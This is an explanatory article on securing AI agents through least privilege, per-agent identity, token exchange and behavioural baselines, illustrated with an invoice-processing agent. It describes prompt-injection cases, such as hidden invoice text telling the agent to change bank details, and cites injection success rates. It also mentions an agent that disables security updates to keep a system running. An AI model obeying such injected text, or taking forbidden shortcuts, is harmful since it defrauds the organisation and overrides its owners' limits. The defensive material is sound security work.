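# Least privilege, continuous authentication and behavioural baselines for AI agents

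## The three controls and why AI agents strain them

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction. The model itself produces only text, some of which is tool calls. A tool call is one request to a tool, such as to read a file or send an email, with arguments that specify which file or address. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, passes the call to the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to produce its next step. The harness can also block a call.

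An agent that works on live systems needs credentials, and a credential gives the same access whether the agent uses it well or badly. Organisations can limit the harm with three controls from identity security. Least privilege means that the agent holds only the permissions its current job requires. Continuous authentication means verifying who is acting, and usually with what authority, repeatedly during a run instead of once at the start. A behavioural baseline is a description of the agent's normal activity, learned from records, that the organisation compares with new activity. Security engineers developed all three controls for employees, their computers and conventional programs before language-model agents existed.

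Suppose a company runs an invoice agent. Suppliers email their invoices to a shared mailbox. The agent reads each invoice, finds the matching purchase order in the accounting system, compares quantities and prices, and drafts a payment if they agree. A person in the finance team releases the payment. The agent therefore needs to read one mailbox, read purchase orders and create draft payments. It doesn't need to send money or change a supplier's bank details, but a hurried administrator could allow both by giving it a clerk's whole role. Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can also send the agent something to read.

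### Where the controls come from

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may do what it asks. Saltzer and Schroeder made much the same distinction in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and used "principal" for the entity that receives authorizations and so can be held to account. When a draft payment reaches the accounting system, authentication confirms that the invoice agent sent it and authorization determines whether that agent may create draft payments at all, but neither determines whether this particular payment is a good idea.

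Least privilege comes from the same paper. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as quoted in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides (Levchenko, 2017). Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. This reasoning applies whatever caused the error, which is probably why the principle transfers to agents so readily.

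The paper also contains an early form of continuous authentication. Under its principle of complete mediation, a system checks every access to every object, and its designers distrust any scheme that reuses an earlier result to save time, because permissions may have changed since. Corporate networks mostly relied on strong checks at the perimeter instead. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) explain in *Zero Trust Architecture* that anyone who passed these checks got access to a broad collection of resources. They compare this to an airport, where passengers, staff and crew mix beyond the security checkpoint and everyone there is treated as trusted.

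Zero trust replaces that arrangement. The Jericho Forum publicised the underlying idea in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later named it. Rose and colleagues, writing for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assume that an attacker is already inside the network. In their design, a policy decision point, separate from the requester, determines whether to allow or deny access, and an enforcement point opens or closes the connection accordingly. Both should be as close to the resource as possible to keep the area of unexamined trust behind them small.

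NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" leaves the frequency of checks fairly loose. It defines zero trust in terms of per-request decisions, yet under one of its seven tenets the organisation grants access per session, after a check that may have happened only "sometime recently". The organisation then chooses what triggers a new check, such as elapsed time, a request for a new resource or unusual activity. The difference between checking each session and checking each request may not matter much for a person at a laptop, but an agent can do a great deal of work inside one session.

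Behavioural baselines originated separately, in billing records. In *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), James P. Anderson Co. proposed using the logs that a customer's machines already kept to work out a "normal" range for each user, based on the hours they worked, how long their jobs ran, and which files and programs they used. A masquerader, someone who uses another person's password, passes the identity check, but their activity is added to the real user's and so ought to show up. A legitimate user who abuses their access is harder to catch because the session may contain nothing unusual, and the firm thought that small abuses probably could not be detected by any satisfactory statistical method.

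Later researchers built baselines for more kinds of things. SRI, a research institute, built NIDES, a system that learned normal behaviour for users, groups, remote hosts and the monitored system as a whole. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) did the same for programs in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*. They found that short sequences of the requests a running program makes to its operating system were enough to tell normal from abnormal operation in several common Unix programs. In 2020 Rose and colleagues included "measured deviations from observed usage patterns" among the inputs to an access decision, so a baseline may feed the policy decision point directly.

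### Four ways the invoice agent can do harm

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries issued joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It lists many risks, and most of those that matter for the invoice agent involve theft, hijacking, misunderstanding or shortcuts.

A thief who gets hold of the agent's credential can send requests to the accounting system under the agent's name, without involving the language model. The agencies blame this on keys that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect poorly.

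An outsider may instead hijack the agent through prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that causes it to follow the outsider's instructions. For example, a fraudster could hide white text on an invoice's white background, claiming that the supplier's bank details have changed and telling the agent to update the record before preparing the payment. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an order to approve the application in a CV. SQL injection is an older attack in which a database executes text that a visitor typed into a web page. Programmers learned to prevent it by keeping commands and data separate. David C argues that this defence is unavailable against prompt injection because a language model takes in its instructions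 and the invoice as a single text and predicts what comes next, with no inherent distinction between the two. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and he warns buyers against products that claim to "stop" it.

Measured success rates for prompt injection are low per attempt but worrying over many attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Some attempts succeeded against every model, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need to send about 140 emails for an even chance of at least one success at the lower rate, and about eight at the higher. Real attempts aren't independent, and contest entrants are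 presumably better at this than the average fraudster, so these estimates give only a sense of scale.

Newer models have since come out, and the contest has continued. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan ran further rounds up to August 2026, in which contestants tried to cause harms such as unintended financial transactions. Outside the contest, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days that summer. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to attack agents.

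The other two harms can occur without an attacker. The agent may misread its task. Asked to clear the overdue invoices, it might prepare payments for all of them, including those finance is disputing. Or it may understand the task but take a shortcut its owner would forbid. If an invoice has no purchase order, an agent with permission to create purchase orders can write one to match. The agencies give the example of an agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime, and which disables security updates because they cause reboots.

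| Harm | Least privilege | Continuous authentication | Behavioural baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Limits the thief to the agent's own permissions | Can shut the thief out | Can reveal use from a new place or in unusual volume |
| Prompt injection | Limits what the hijacker can reach | Does little, unless the check also examines the action | Can reveal actions unlike the agent's usual ones |
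| Misread task | Limits the size of the mistake | Does little | Can reveal a sudden change in volume or type of action |
| Forbidden shortcut | Prevents it if the agent lacks the permission | Does little | Can reveal a new shortcut, but may absorb a habitual one |

Continuous authentication helps in the fewest cases. It can stop a thief if a copy of the credential isn't enough to authenticate. In the other three rows the request comes from the genuine agent, so proving identity doesn't help, and only re-checking the agent's authority might. In the terms James P. Anderson Co. used in 1980, the thief is a masquerader and the rest are legitimate users who misuse their access, the group the company expected to be harder to detect. Least privilege helps in every row, but it can't remove access the job requires, so an agent that must draft payments can still draft a wrong one.

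### The confused deputy

Prompt injection belongs to an older family of failures known as confused deputy problems, in which a trusted program is led to use its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler (a program that translates other programs into runnable form) had permission to write in its home directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

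Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler acted with authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and had no way to keep them separate. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The compiler would use its own token for the statistics and the user's token for the debugging output. A user without a token for the billing file could then not damage it.

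The six agencies describe a modern version in a scenario close to the invoice agent's work. An organisation deploys an agent to manage procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. Then an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and, through carefully worded requests, uses the agent's excess privileges to modify contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alert and appear in the logs as the work of a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

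The agencies offer this as an illustration and don't claim it happened. It is useful because each control fails for an ordinary reason. The permissions were set too wide for convenience, nobody reviewed them afterwards, and the monitoring treated log entries under a familiar name as safe.

Hardy's remedy works for a compiler because its code always determines which of its two jobs it is doing. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because they can't reliably distinguish acting for the owner from acting for the author of an email. He therefore puts more weight on limits outside the model. He also repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the invoice agent from doing its job, since no stranger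 may draft payments in the company's books. A looser reading would allow a stranger's invoice to lead to a draft payment but nothing more.

### What the six agencies ask for

According to its notice, NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) is dated 1 May and was written by the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

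They want organisations to limit each agent's privileges to the exact resources, operations and time periods its task needs. Extra rights for a sub-task should end with the sub-task. Agents should be unable to change their own privileges, and high-impact actions should require credentials issued just in time.

The agencies ask for much more than one authentication check per session. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity and give fresh proof of it before every privileged call, and a central policy decision point should verify identity and authorization for each request. The agencies also ask for attestation, which is signed evidence that a machine is running the expected, unmodified software. Their position is closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation than to the looser of NIST's formulations. They illustrate the reason with a scenario in which a customer-support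 agent keeps relying on cached authorization decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components.

For monitoring, they recommend anomaly detection "using rules or behavioural baselines", with alerts or pauses when something unusual happens. The records should cover prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and actions. They also recommend that organisations look for gaps between an agent's stated intentions and its actions, and reduce its trust level after anomalies.

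The agencies' overarching advice is that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would leave little need for fresh cryptographic proof before privileged calls and would probably rule out the invoice agent. But the agencies also tell organisations to start with low-risk tasks, extend access in stages and require human approval for high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some agents to do riskier work. The invoice agent is a borderline case because it handles money but a person releases every payment. Whether it counts as low-risk depends on how carefully that person checks. The guidance contains no measurements of how well any of its recommended practices work, and the agencies concede that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

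### The assumptions agents break

Least privilege depends on a job being stable enough for someone to write down its permissions in advance. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue for applying the 1975 principles to agents, but acknowledge that an agent's plan changes as new facts and clarifications arrive, so hand-written access rules soon fit it badly. The invoice agent's job looks fixed until an invoice refers to a contract amendment and the agent needs the contract repository, which nobody gave it access to. If the administrator grants that access permanently, the agent keeps it for every later invoice, including the fraudulent ones. If the administrator refuses, the invoice waits for a person. The problem is far worse for general-purpose assistants, since almost any permission might be necessary for some request.

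Older authentication and monitoring practices also assume a human pace. A person logs in, works for some hours and goes home, which leaves time for somebody to look into an odd request. The agencies warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, so that bad behaviour goes unnoticed. Time of day, one of the first signals that James P. Anderson Co. proposed, also loses most of its value. The firm observed that nobody can detect use outside normal hours if normal hours can be any hour of any day. This is the case for an agent that processes invoices whenever they arrive.

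Behavioural baselines for software depend on a fixed program. Hofmeyr and colleagues could record a program's normal behaviour by exercising as many of its normal modes of use as possible, or by tracing it in live use. Both methods rely on the program continuing to behave much as it did when it was recorded, but an agent may act differently when given the same request twice. Attestation is also less informative for agents. It can show that nobody has altered the software, which for a conventional program is good evidence of what it will do. But an invoice agent that a fraudster has just hijacked would pass, because the fraudster changed only what the agent read.

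## Giving each agent its own identity and credentials

An organisation can only control the agents it knows about, so it needs an inventory before it issues credentials. A team that deployed an agent officially can register it. Agents that employees installed or wrote for themselves are harder to find. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a vendor's estimate that security teams see roughly a third of the AI in use at their organisations. The vendor drew that figure from customers of its own discovery product, so it may not hold elsewhere.

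### Finding the agents already at work

Two obvious places to look for agents are the systems they use and employees' computers. The administrator of an accounting system, for example, can list every account and key with access and ask who owns each. On employees' computers, an agent may leave traces in program names, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration files and execution history. A commercial product leaves most of these traces, but a home-made agent can be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer or product name.

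Such scripts are hard to distinguish from ordinary automation by behaviour alone, because both typically keep a connection to a remote service open and run commands on the machine. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. A detector that ignores which service a program is connected to must flag both the agent and its twin or neither. Canale and Soulis's open-source Windows program, Agent Detector, therefore checks whether a process is connected to a known AI service and has also started a shell, a program that runs typed commands.

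In November 2026 they tested it on one laptop against three simpler detectors. They built 12 synthetic agents, most of which contacted real AI services with an invalid key, so no model ran. They also ran nine harmless workloads: three exact twins of the agents, five common developer tasks and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting. The results below are for an ordinary user account, and they count an agent or workload as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of five runs.

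| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the perfect score makes the program look better than it is. Two of the 12 agents showed up in only three of the five runs. Earlier versions of the program failed on five of the test cases, and the researchers corrected it before the final runs. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found is 74% to 100%.

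The more serious limit is timing. Many AI providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector identifies them from the computer's temporary records of domain names it has looked up. In the tests, these records expired within five minutes, while the connections stayed open. Agent Detector normally scans once an hour, so if an agent opens one connection and keeps it all day, the chance that a scan runs before the record expires is at best one in twelve. For OpenAI, whose records last no more than a minute, it is about one in sixty. Anthropic publishes a dedicated range of addresses, which avoids the problem. Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

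Suppose a clerk has written a private version of the invoice agent. It would probably read the mailbox and the accounting system through web requests and never start a shell. If it used Anthropic's models, a scan run while it was connected would still report a program using an AI service. If its provider used shared addresses, the finding would fall below the alert threshold. The accounting system's list of keys might reveal the agent instead, but if it signs in with the clerk's own password, neither the scan nor the list is likely to reveal it.

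Agent Detector shows the user the organisation's AI policy and records that they accepted the notice, but doesn't block what it finds. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking pushes people towards personal devices, where the organisation sees nothing, and that most users mean well. Their reasoning seems sensible, but they haven't yet tested the program on a real workforce, so nobody knows how many people would register their agents after reading the notice.

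### What the registry records

Once the organisation has found an agent and decided to keep it, the agent needs an entry that both people and access systems can use. The entry for the invoice agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Name | finance/invoice-agent | Appears in credentials and logs |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Answers questions and approves changes |
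| Purpose | Match invoices with purchase orders and draft payments | Gives reviewers a standard for judging the permissions |
| Model and instructions | Provider, model version and a fingerprint of the standing instructions | Shows when the agent's behaviour may have changed |
| Permissions | Read one mailbox and purchase orders; create draft payments | Lets reviewers spot extra access |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | Ends the agent's access unless the owner renews it |

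There is no settled list of fields for an agent's identity record. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST staff asked the public which details are essential, and whether they should be fixed or change with each task. A mixture probably works best. The name and owner should last as long as the agent does, and each run should get its own number so that investigators can tell runs apart.

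*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) is a detailed single-author proposal for extending a common sign-in standard. It requires the agent's type, model, provider and an identifier for the running instance, but only recommends the version. The version matters a good deal for the invoice agent, because a new one may handle the same invoice differently. The proposal treats the provider as the accountable party, which is little help with an in-house agent, because the company already knows it is responsible and needs to know which employee to call.

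Registries also need to hold a large number of identities. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of corporate systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one, which is too many to maintain by hand. Booth and colleagues suggest SCIM, an existing standard for automatically creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. SCIM could be used to close the invoice agent's accounts on all of those systems when the expiry date in the registry passes.

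### Whose name is in the log

How an agent signs in determines what an investigator can learn afterwards. Suppose Amina Yusuf, a finance clerk, asks the invoice agent to work through a backlog. One supplier has billed £4,900, but the agent drafts a payment of £9,400, and a colleague releases it. When the supplier reports the overpayment, someone opens the accounting system's log.

| Arrangement | Log entry | What the investigator can conclude |
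|---|---|---|
| The agent uses Amina's account | a.yusuf created draft 5531, £9,400 | Amina seems to have entered the wrong amount |
| The agent shares a service account, one that belongs to software instead of a person | svc-finance created draft 5531, £9,400 | One of several programs did it, for an unknown person |
| The agent has its own identity and acts for Amina | invoice-agent, run 8841, for a.yusuf, created draft 5531, £9,400 | The agent did it at Amina's request, and run 8841 has further records |

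If the agent borrows Amina's account, she gets the blame for what it does. If she can also release payments, so can the agent, and her name on both steps would no longer prove that a person had looked at the payment. The company also can't shut the agent out without locking her out too. Similarly, disabling a shared service account stops every program that uses it.

Both arrangements are common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* reports that the practice of employees handing their own credentials to agents has spread quickly. It calls credential sharing a bad idea "in all contexts", because the organisation can no longer establish who carried out a transaction. The post also criticises running agents on a laptop under the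 user's local account, where they can impersonate the user and access whatever the user can. These agents are also hard to include in a central registry, and running them this way encourages people to keep fixed credentials in local files.

NIST accepts that local agents will persist, since many developers prefer them. For these it recommends a hardened harness or a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the agent can run code without reaching the rest of the machine. Consumer services such as online shops are in a worse position, because they have little control over their customers' agents and may not be able to tell the agents from the customers.

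Even with a separate identity, an investigator can't tell from the third log entry whether the agent misread the invoice or followed an instruction hidden in it. The company also has to decide whose name to record when nobody asked for the work, as when an invoice arrives at three in the morning. An accurate entry would name only the agent, whose owner could be looked up in the registry. If the company always filled in the finance director's name, the log would look complete but, as with the borrowed account, would wrongly link a person to the agent's work.

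### Keys that last too long

The quickest way to connect an agent to another service is often to give it an API key, a secret string that a program sends with each request. NIST objects that the key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it, and that it usually gives access to the whole service. A long-lived bearer token is a digital credential that also works for anyone who holds it, but it can at least carry some limits on what the holder may do.

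People often leave these secrets unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, where a thief or an agent may find them. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may come across an orphaned credential and use it to gain more. If the invoice agent can read a folder where someone once saved an administrator's key, it could use that key to do things its own permissions don't allow.

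NIST's remedy is to issue credentials that last no longer than the agents using them, limit each to one service, and where possible require the sender to prove that it holds a matching secret key. Most of the necessary standards already exist. The remaining difficulty is giving a program its first credential without storing another secret beside it.

### Issuing an identity and exchanging it for a token

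SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, addresses that difficulty by giving running programs cryptographic identities. SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE establishes which program is running but not what it may do. For that, the organisation can use OAuth, the usual standard for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* combines both kinds of mechanism, checking the running program first and then exchanging tokens. For the invoice agent, the process would go roughly as follows.

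1. An administrator registers the name finance/invoice-agent with the SPIRE server, along with properties that the genuine program should have, such as the group of machines it runs on and the fingerprint of its software package.
2. The agent's harness starts and asks a SPIRE helper on the same machine for an identity. It presents no password. The server has already checked the machine, and the helper now asks the operating system about the process that made the request.
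3. If the process has the registered properties, the harness receives a signed identity document containing the agent's name. The document soon expires, and the helper supplies a new one before it does.
4. Amina, who has signed in as usual, asks the agent to process the backlog. The harness sends the company's authorization server a token that represents her and the identity document that represents the agent.
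5. The authorization server verifies both and checks whether this agent may act for Amina. If so, it issues a short-lived OAuth token with Amina as the subject and the invoice agent as the actor. The token works only at the accounting system and only for the listed permissions.
6. The harness sends the token with the draft payment. The accounting system checks the signature, expiry date and permissions, then writes both names in its log.

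In OAuth, the fourth and fifth steps are called token exchange. The "act" field in the resulting token holds the agent's name, which distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Without that field, the token would identify only Amina to the accounting system.

The harness handles every credential in this sequence, and the language model needs none of them. A fraudster can't use prompt injection to make the model reveal a token it has never received. The protection disappears if the harness prints tokens in error messages that the model reads or saves them in files the agent can open.

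SPIFFE identifies only part of what most people mean by "the agent". Otsuka and colleagues point out that the identity document authenticates only the container, the packaged program. The agent's behaviour depends largely on its model and its standing instructions, which may be stored elsewhere. An employee could rewrite those instructions to approve any invoice under £10,000, and the invoice agent would still receive the same identity. The registry's fingerprint of the instructions would help only if some component compares it with the instructions in use.

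The sequence also assumes that the accounting system accepts OAuth tokens and can record an actor. If an older product takes only an API key, the company can keep the key in an intermediate service that accepts the agent's token and forwards the request. The accounting system will log the request as coming from the intermediate service, so the full record exists only if that service keeps its own log.

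### Passing identity to sub-agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of their work to other agents. The invoice agent might start a sub-agent to search for purchase orders while it reads the next invoice. Passing on its own token would be simplest, but then the sub-agent could also draft payments, and nobody could tell from the log which of the two had acted.

A better method is to give the sub-agent its own identity and repeat the token exchange. The new token would still have Amina as its subject, but it would list the sub-agent as the actor and the invoice agent as the previous actor. Its only permission would be to read purchase orders. Otsuka and colleagues state that each delegation must narrow the set of permitted actions. Otherwise a sub-agent could accumulate powers that Amina never granted.

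OAuth works well for a single delegation but much less well for chains. Its token-exchange standard allows earlier actors to be listed, but only as background information, and access decisions depend on the subject and the current actor. The accounting system could log that the request came through the invoice agent but could not verify that each handover was legitimate. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several delegations, which they consider the central gap in accountability.

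Nagabhushanaradhya proposes that each handover add a record of who delegated to whom, when, with what permissions, and which server approved it. The receiving system checks that the records are in order, that it trusts every server involved, that the recipient in one record is the delegator in the next, and that no step adds permissions. It also verifies any signatures, enforces any extra restrictions and can reject chains that are too long.

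If the purchase-order sub-agent presented a chain that included permission to change suppliers' bank details, the accounting system would refuse the request, because the invoice agent never had that permission to give. But if a hijacked invoice agent asked a payment sub-agent to draft a false payment, every check would pass and the fraudster wouldn't appear in the chain.

Another obstacle is that many sub-agents are additional conversations with a model, run by the same harness, rather than separate programs. SPIFFE identifies running processes, so it would give them all one identity. To distinguish them, the harness would have to request a different token for each and label them itself, and the accounting system would have to trust those labels. An organisation that wants independent proof of a sub-agent's identity therefore needs to run it as a separate process.

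NIST points to a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry information about authority through a delegation chain and ensure that the authority shrinks along the way. NIST says such standards are still evolving. For now, an organisation can avoid much of the trouble by keeping chains short and having sub-agents return results to the main agent instead of acting on live systems.

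### The NIST project on agent identity

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them, is planning a project on these questions. The February concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment until 2 April 2026, proposed examining how to identify agents, authorize them, link them to the users they act for, log their actions, and track the data that influenced them. The standards under consideration included OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM.

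The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for Galluzzo's 10 November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. A separate NIST request for information on agent security covered some of the same ground. The Technology Policy Institute's review of those filings, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), reports a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Okta, Cloudflare and others asked for unique, verifiable agent credentials that organisations can revoke at machine speed. Some of these companies sell identity services and so have a commercial interest in the request, but it agrees with what the six cyber agencies recommended in May.

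NCCoE has renamed the project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". The project page's definition of an agent is almost word for word the one in the February paper, so the project doesn't appear to have moved to more powerful systems. The concept paper still has "AI" in its title.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. These appear to be the final version of the report that *Back to the Future* had recommended in draft a few weeks earlier. On 27 October, NIST published the second post in the *Back to the Future* series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

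The NCCoE's main product will be a practice guide, with a worked example from its laboratories and the lessons its staff learned from building it. The demonstration was still only "planned" in the notice for the November talk. The initial work will cover agents that an enterprise runs itself, such as the invoice agent, but not agents from untrusted outside sources. If a supplier starts using its own agent to submit invoices and argue about late payments, the company will need other guidance on how to identify that agent.

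## Working out the smallest set of permissions

The registry lists the invoice agent's permissions in one line: read one mailbox and purchase orders, and create draft payments. That is too little detail for an accounting system, because it doesn't specify whether the agent may draft a payment of any size to any bank account, how much of a purchase order it can see, or what it may pass to a sub-agent.

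### Five levels of permission

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe five levels at which an organisation can cut an agent's permissions:

1. Tools: which tools the model can see at all.
2. Steps: whether the current step of the task needs the tool.
3. Arguments: which object, recipient, path or amount a call may name.
4. Data: how much of the result goes back to the model, and with which fields removed.
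5. Delegation: how much of the agent's authority a sub-agent receives.

Ordinary permission systems mostly control access tool by tool. An OAuth token can grant "email.send", for example, without limiting who receives the email. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, contrasts permission to use a bank's transfer operation, which is all that most services offer, with permission to transfer $100 to Bob.

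Roles are often even coarser, and they tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a general read-only role because it is quick to set up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access, so the team grants broader access than the agent needs. Microsoft recommends building roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, instead of around teams or job titles.

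### The invoice agent's policy, broad and narrow

Suppose the mailbox, the accounting system and the contract repository offer 12 tools between them. Five are read-only, one each for messages, purchase orders, supplier records, contracts and the ledger. The other seven send and delete messages, create purchase orders, edit supplier records, and create, edit and release payments. A clerk's role includes all 12.

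| Level | Clerk's role | Narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | All 12 | Read messages, read purchase orders, create draft payments |
| Steps | Any tool at any time | One draft per invoice, after the agent has opened a purchase order |
| Arguments | Any supplier, bank account or amount | The invoice mailbox only; payment to the account on file for the order's supplier, up to the order's unpaid balance less any waiting drafts; the invoice number as the payment reference |
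| Data | Whole records | One message at a time; an order's supplier, items, prices and balance, without bank details |
| Delegation | Everything the agent has | Reading purchase orders only |

The table below compares what a fraudster could do after hijacking the agent with a hidden instruction. The middle column assumes the administrator only cuts the list of tools. The last column assumes that software outside the model enforces every limit.

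| Possible harm | Clerk's role | Three tools, no other limits | Full narrow grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a payment to the fraudster | Yes | No | No |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No |
| Create a false purchase order | Yes | No | No |
| Email company records to an outsider | Yes | No | No |
| Delete the fraudster's message | Yes | No | No |
| Draft a payment to the fraudster's account | Yes | Yes | No |
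| Draft a payment that exceeds the order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draft a payment for goods that never arrived | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 8 | 3 | 1 |

Someone else might divide the harms differently, so the totals are only a rough guide. Still, cutting the list of tools takes a few minutes and removes most of the harms. Setting limits on the tools' arguments takes more thought, but without those limits the fraudster needs only one careless approval to get paid.

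An outsider would gain little from the harm that remains, because the money goes to the supplier named on a genuine order. A dishonest supplier could exploit it by billing before delivery. The company could refuse drafts until the warehouse records the goods as received, but that would also delay payments to suppliers who have agreed to be paid in advance, so choosing the smallest set of permissions is as much a business decision as a security one.

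Limiting the returned data prevents none of the eight harms here. The agent has no tool for sending data out, and the grant fixes the text of the payment reference, which could otherwise leak a little data. The limit would matter if someone later gave the agent an email tool to ask suppliers about their invoices.

The delegation limit stops the purchase-order sub-agent from inheriting the power to draft payments. Surapani and colleagues describe a case without such a limit. An agent that should only summarise invoices finds a payment request in a message and passes it to a finance sub-agent, and the payment system accepts the valid credential. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) identifies the underlying gap in coding agents, where a single policy for the whole task can't give two agents different authority.

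### Why a phone app is easier

Somebody had to know the invoice agent's job in detail to write its narrow grant. For a phone app, that person is the developer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison with Android, whose makers define a set of permissions. An app's developer picks from the set and shows the user that choice at installation. Because the app does a fixed range of things, a reviewer can also inspect its code and check whether, for example, a torch app has any reason to read the user's contacts.

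A general-purpose agent has no such developer and no fixed program to inspect, because the model in effect writes a new program for each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. Nobody could have written the smallest policy before the request arrived, because it would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and would block everything else in GitLab and the rest of the browser session.

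If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs write permission. The system could clear the agent's context before working out a new policy, which is safe but discards useful information. If it keeps the context, it has to work out the new policy while that context may contain text from an outsider.

The user has also taken over part of the developer's job. An app developer has had to read the list of permissions, but Amina Yusuf, the finance clerk, can ask the agent to clear the backlog without knowing that supplier records and payments have separate permissions. She shouldn't need to know this.

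A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that the permissions an agent needs depend on the plan it chooses. Suppose an invoice arrives without an order number. The agent could search all of the supplier's orders, which requires wider read access, or email the supplier, which requires permission to send messages. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so the company has to decide which it considers less risky.

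### Three ways to find the minimum

An expert can write the policy by hand, as the researchers did in *AGENTCAP* (2026). For every tool in a benchmark, they recorded the action, the resource, the kinds of task that may use the tool and any arguments that need protection. They also listed the information an agent must gather before it writes anything, and pairs of permissions that are too dangerous to hold together. They worked from descriptions of the tools and tasks, and fixed the policies before running any tests.

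A company's expert doesn't have a complete list of tasks, so the typical error is to misjudge what the work involves. If the expert guesses too generously, the result is something like the clerk's role, while an overly strict guess can make the job impossible. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a useful check for policies that are too strict. Before judging how coding agents performed under a strict security policy, the researchers replayed the known solution to each task under that policy, and where it failed they tried to write a solution that complied. A finance team could likewise replay last month's correct payments under a new policy to see which ones it blocks.

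The second method is to infer the policy from past use. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) gave 60 harmless requests to each of two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent, and turned the logs into rules. Their software records which tool followed which, groups similar arguments and writes a text pattern for each group. It also sets limits on running time, text length and the hours of the day. The rules wrongly refused eight of 80 new harmless requests and missed two of 20 misleading ones.

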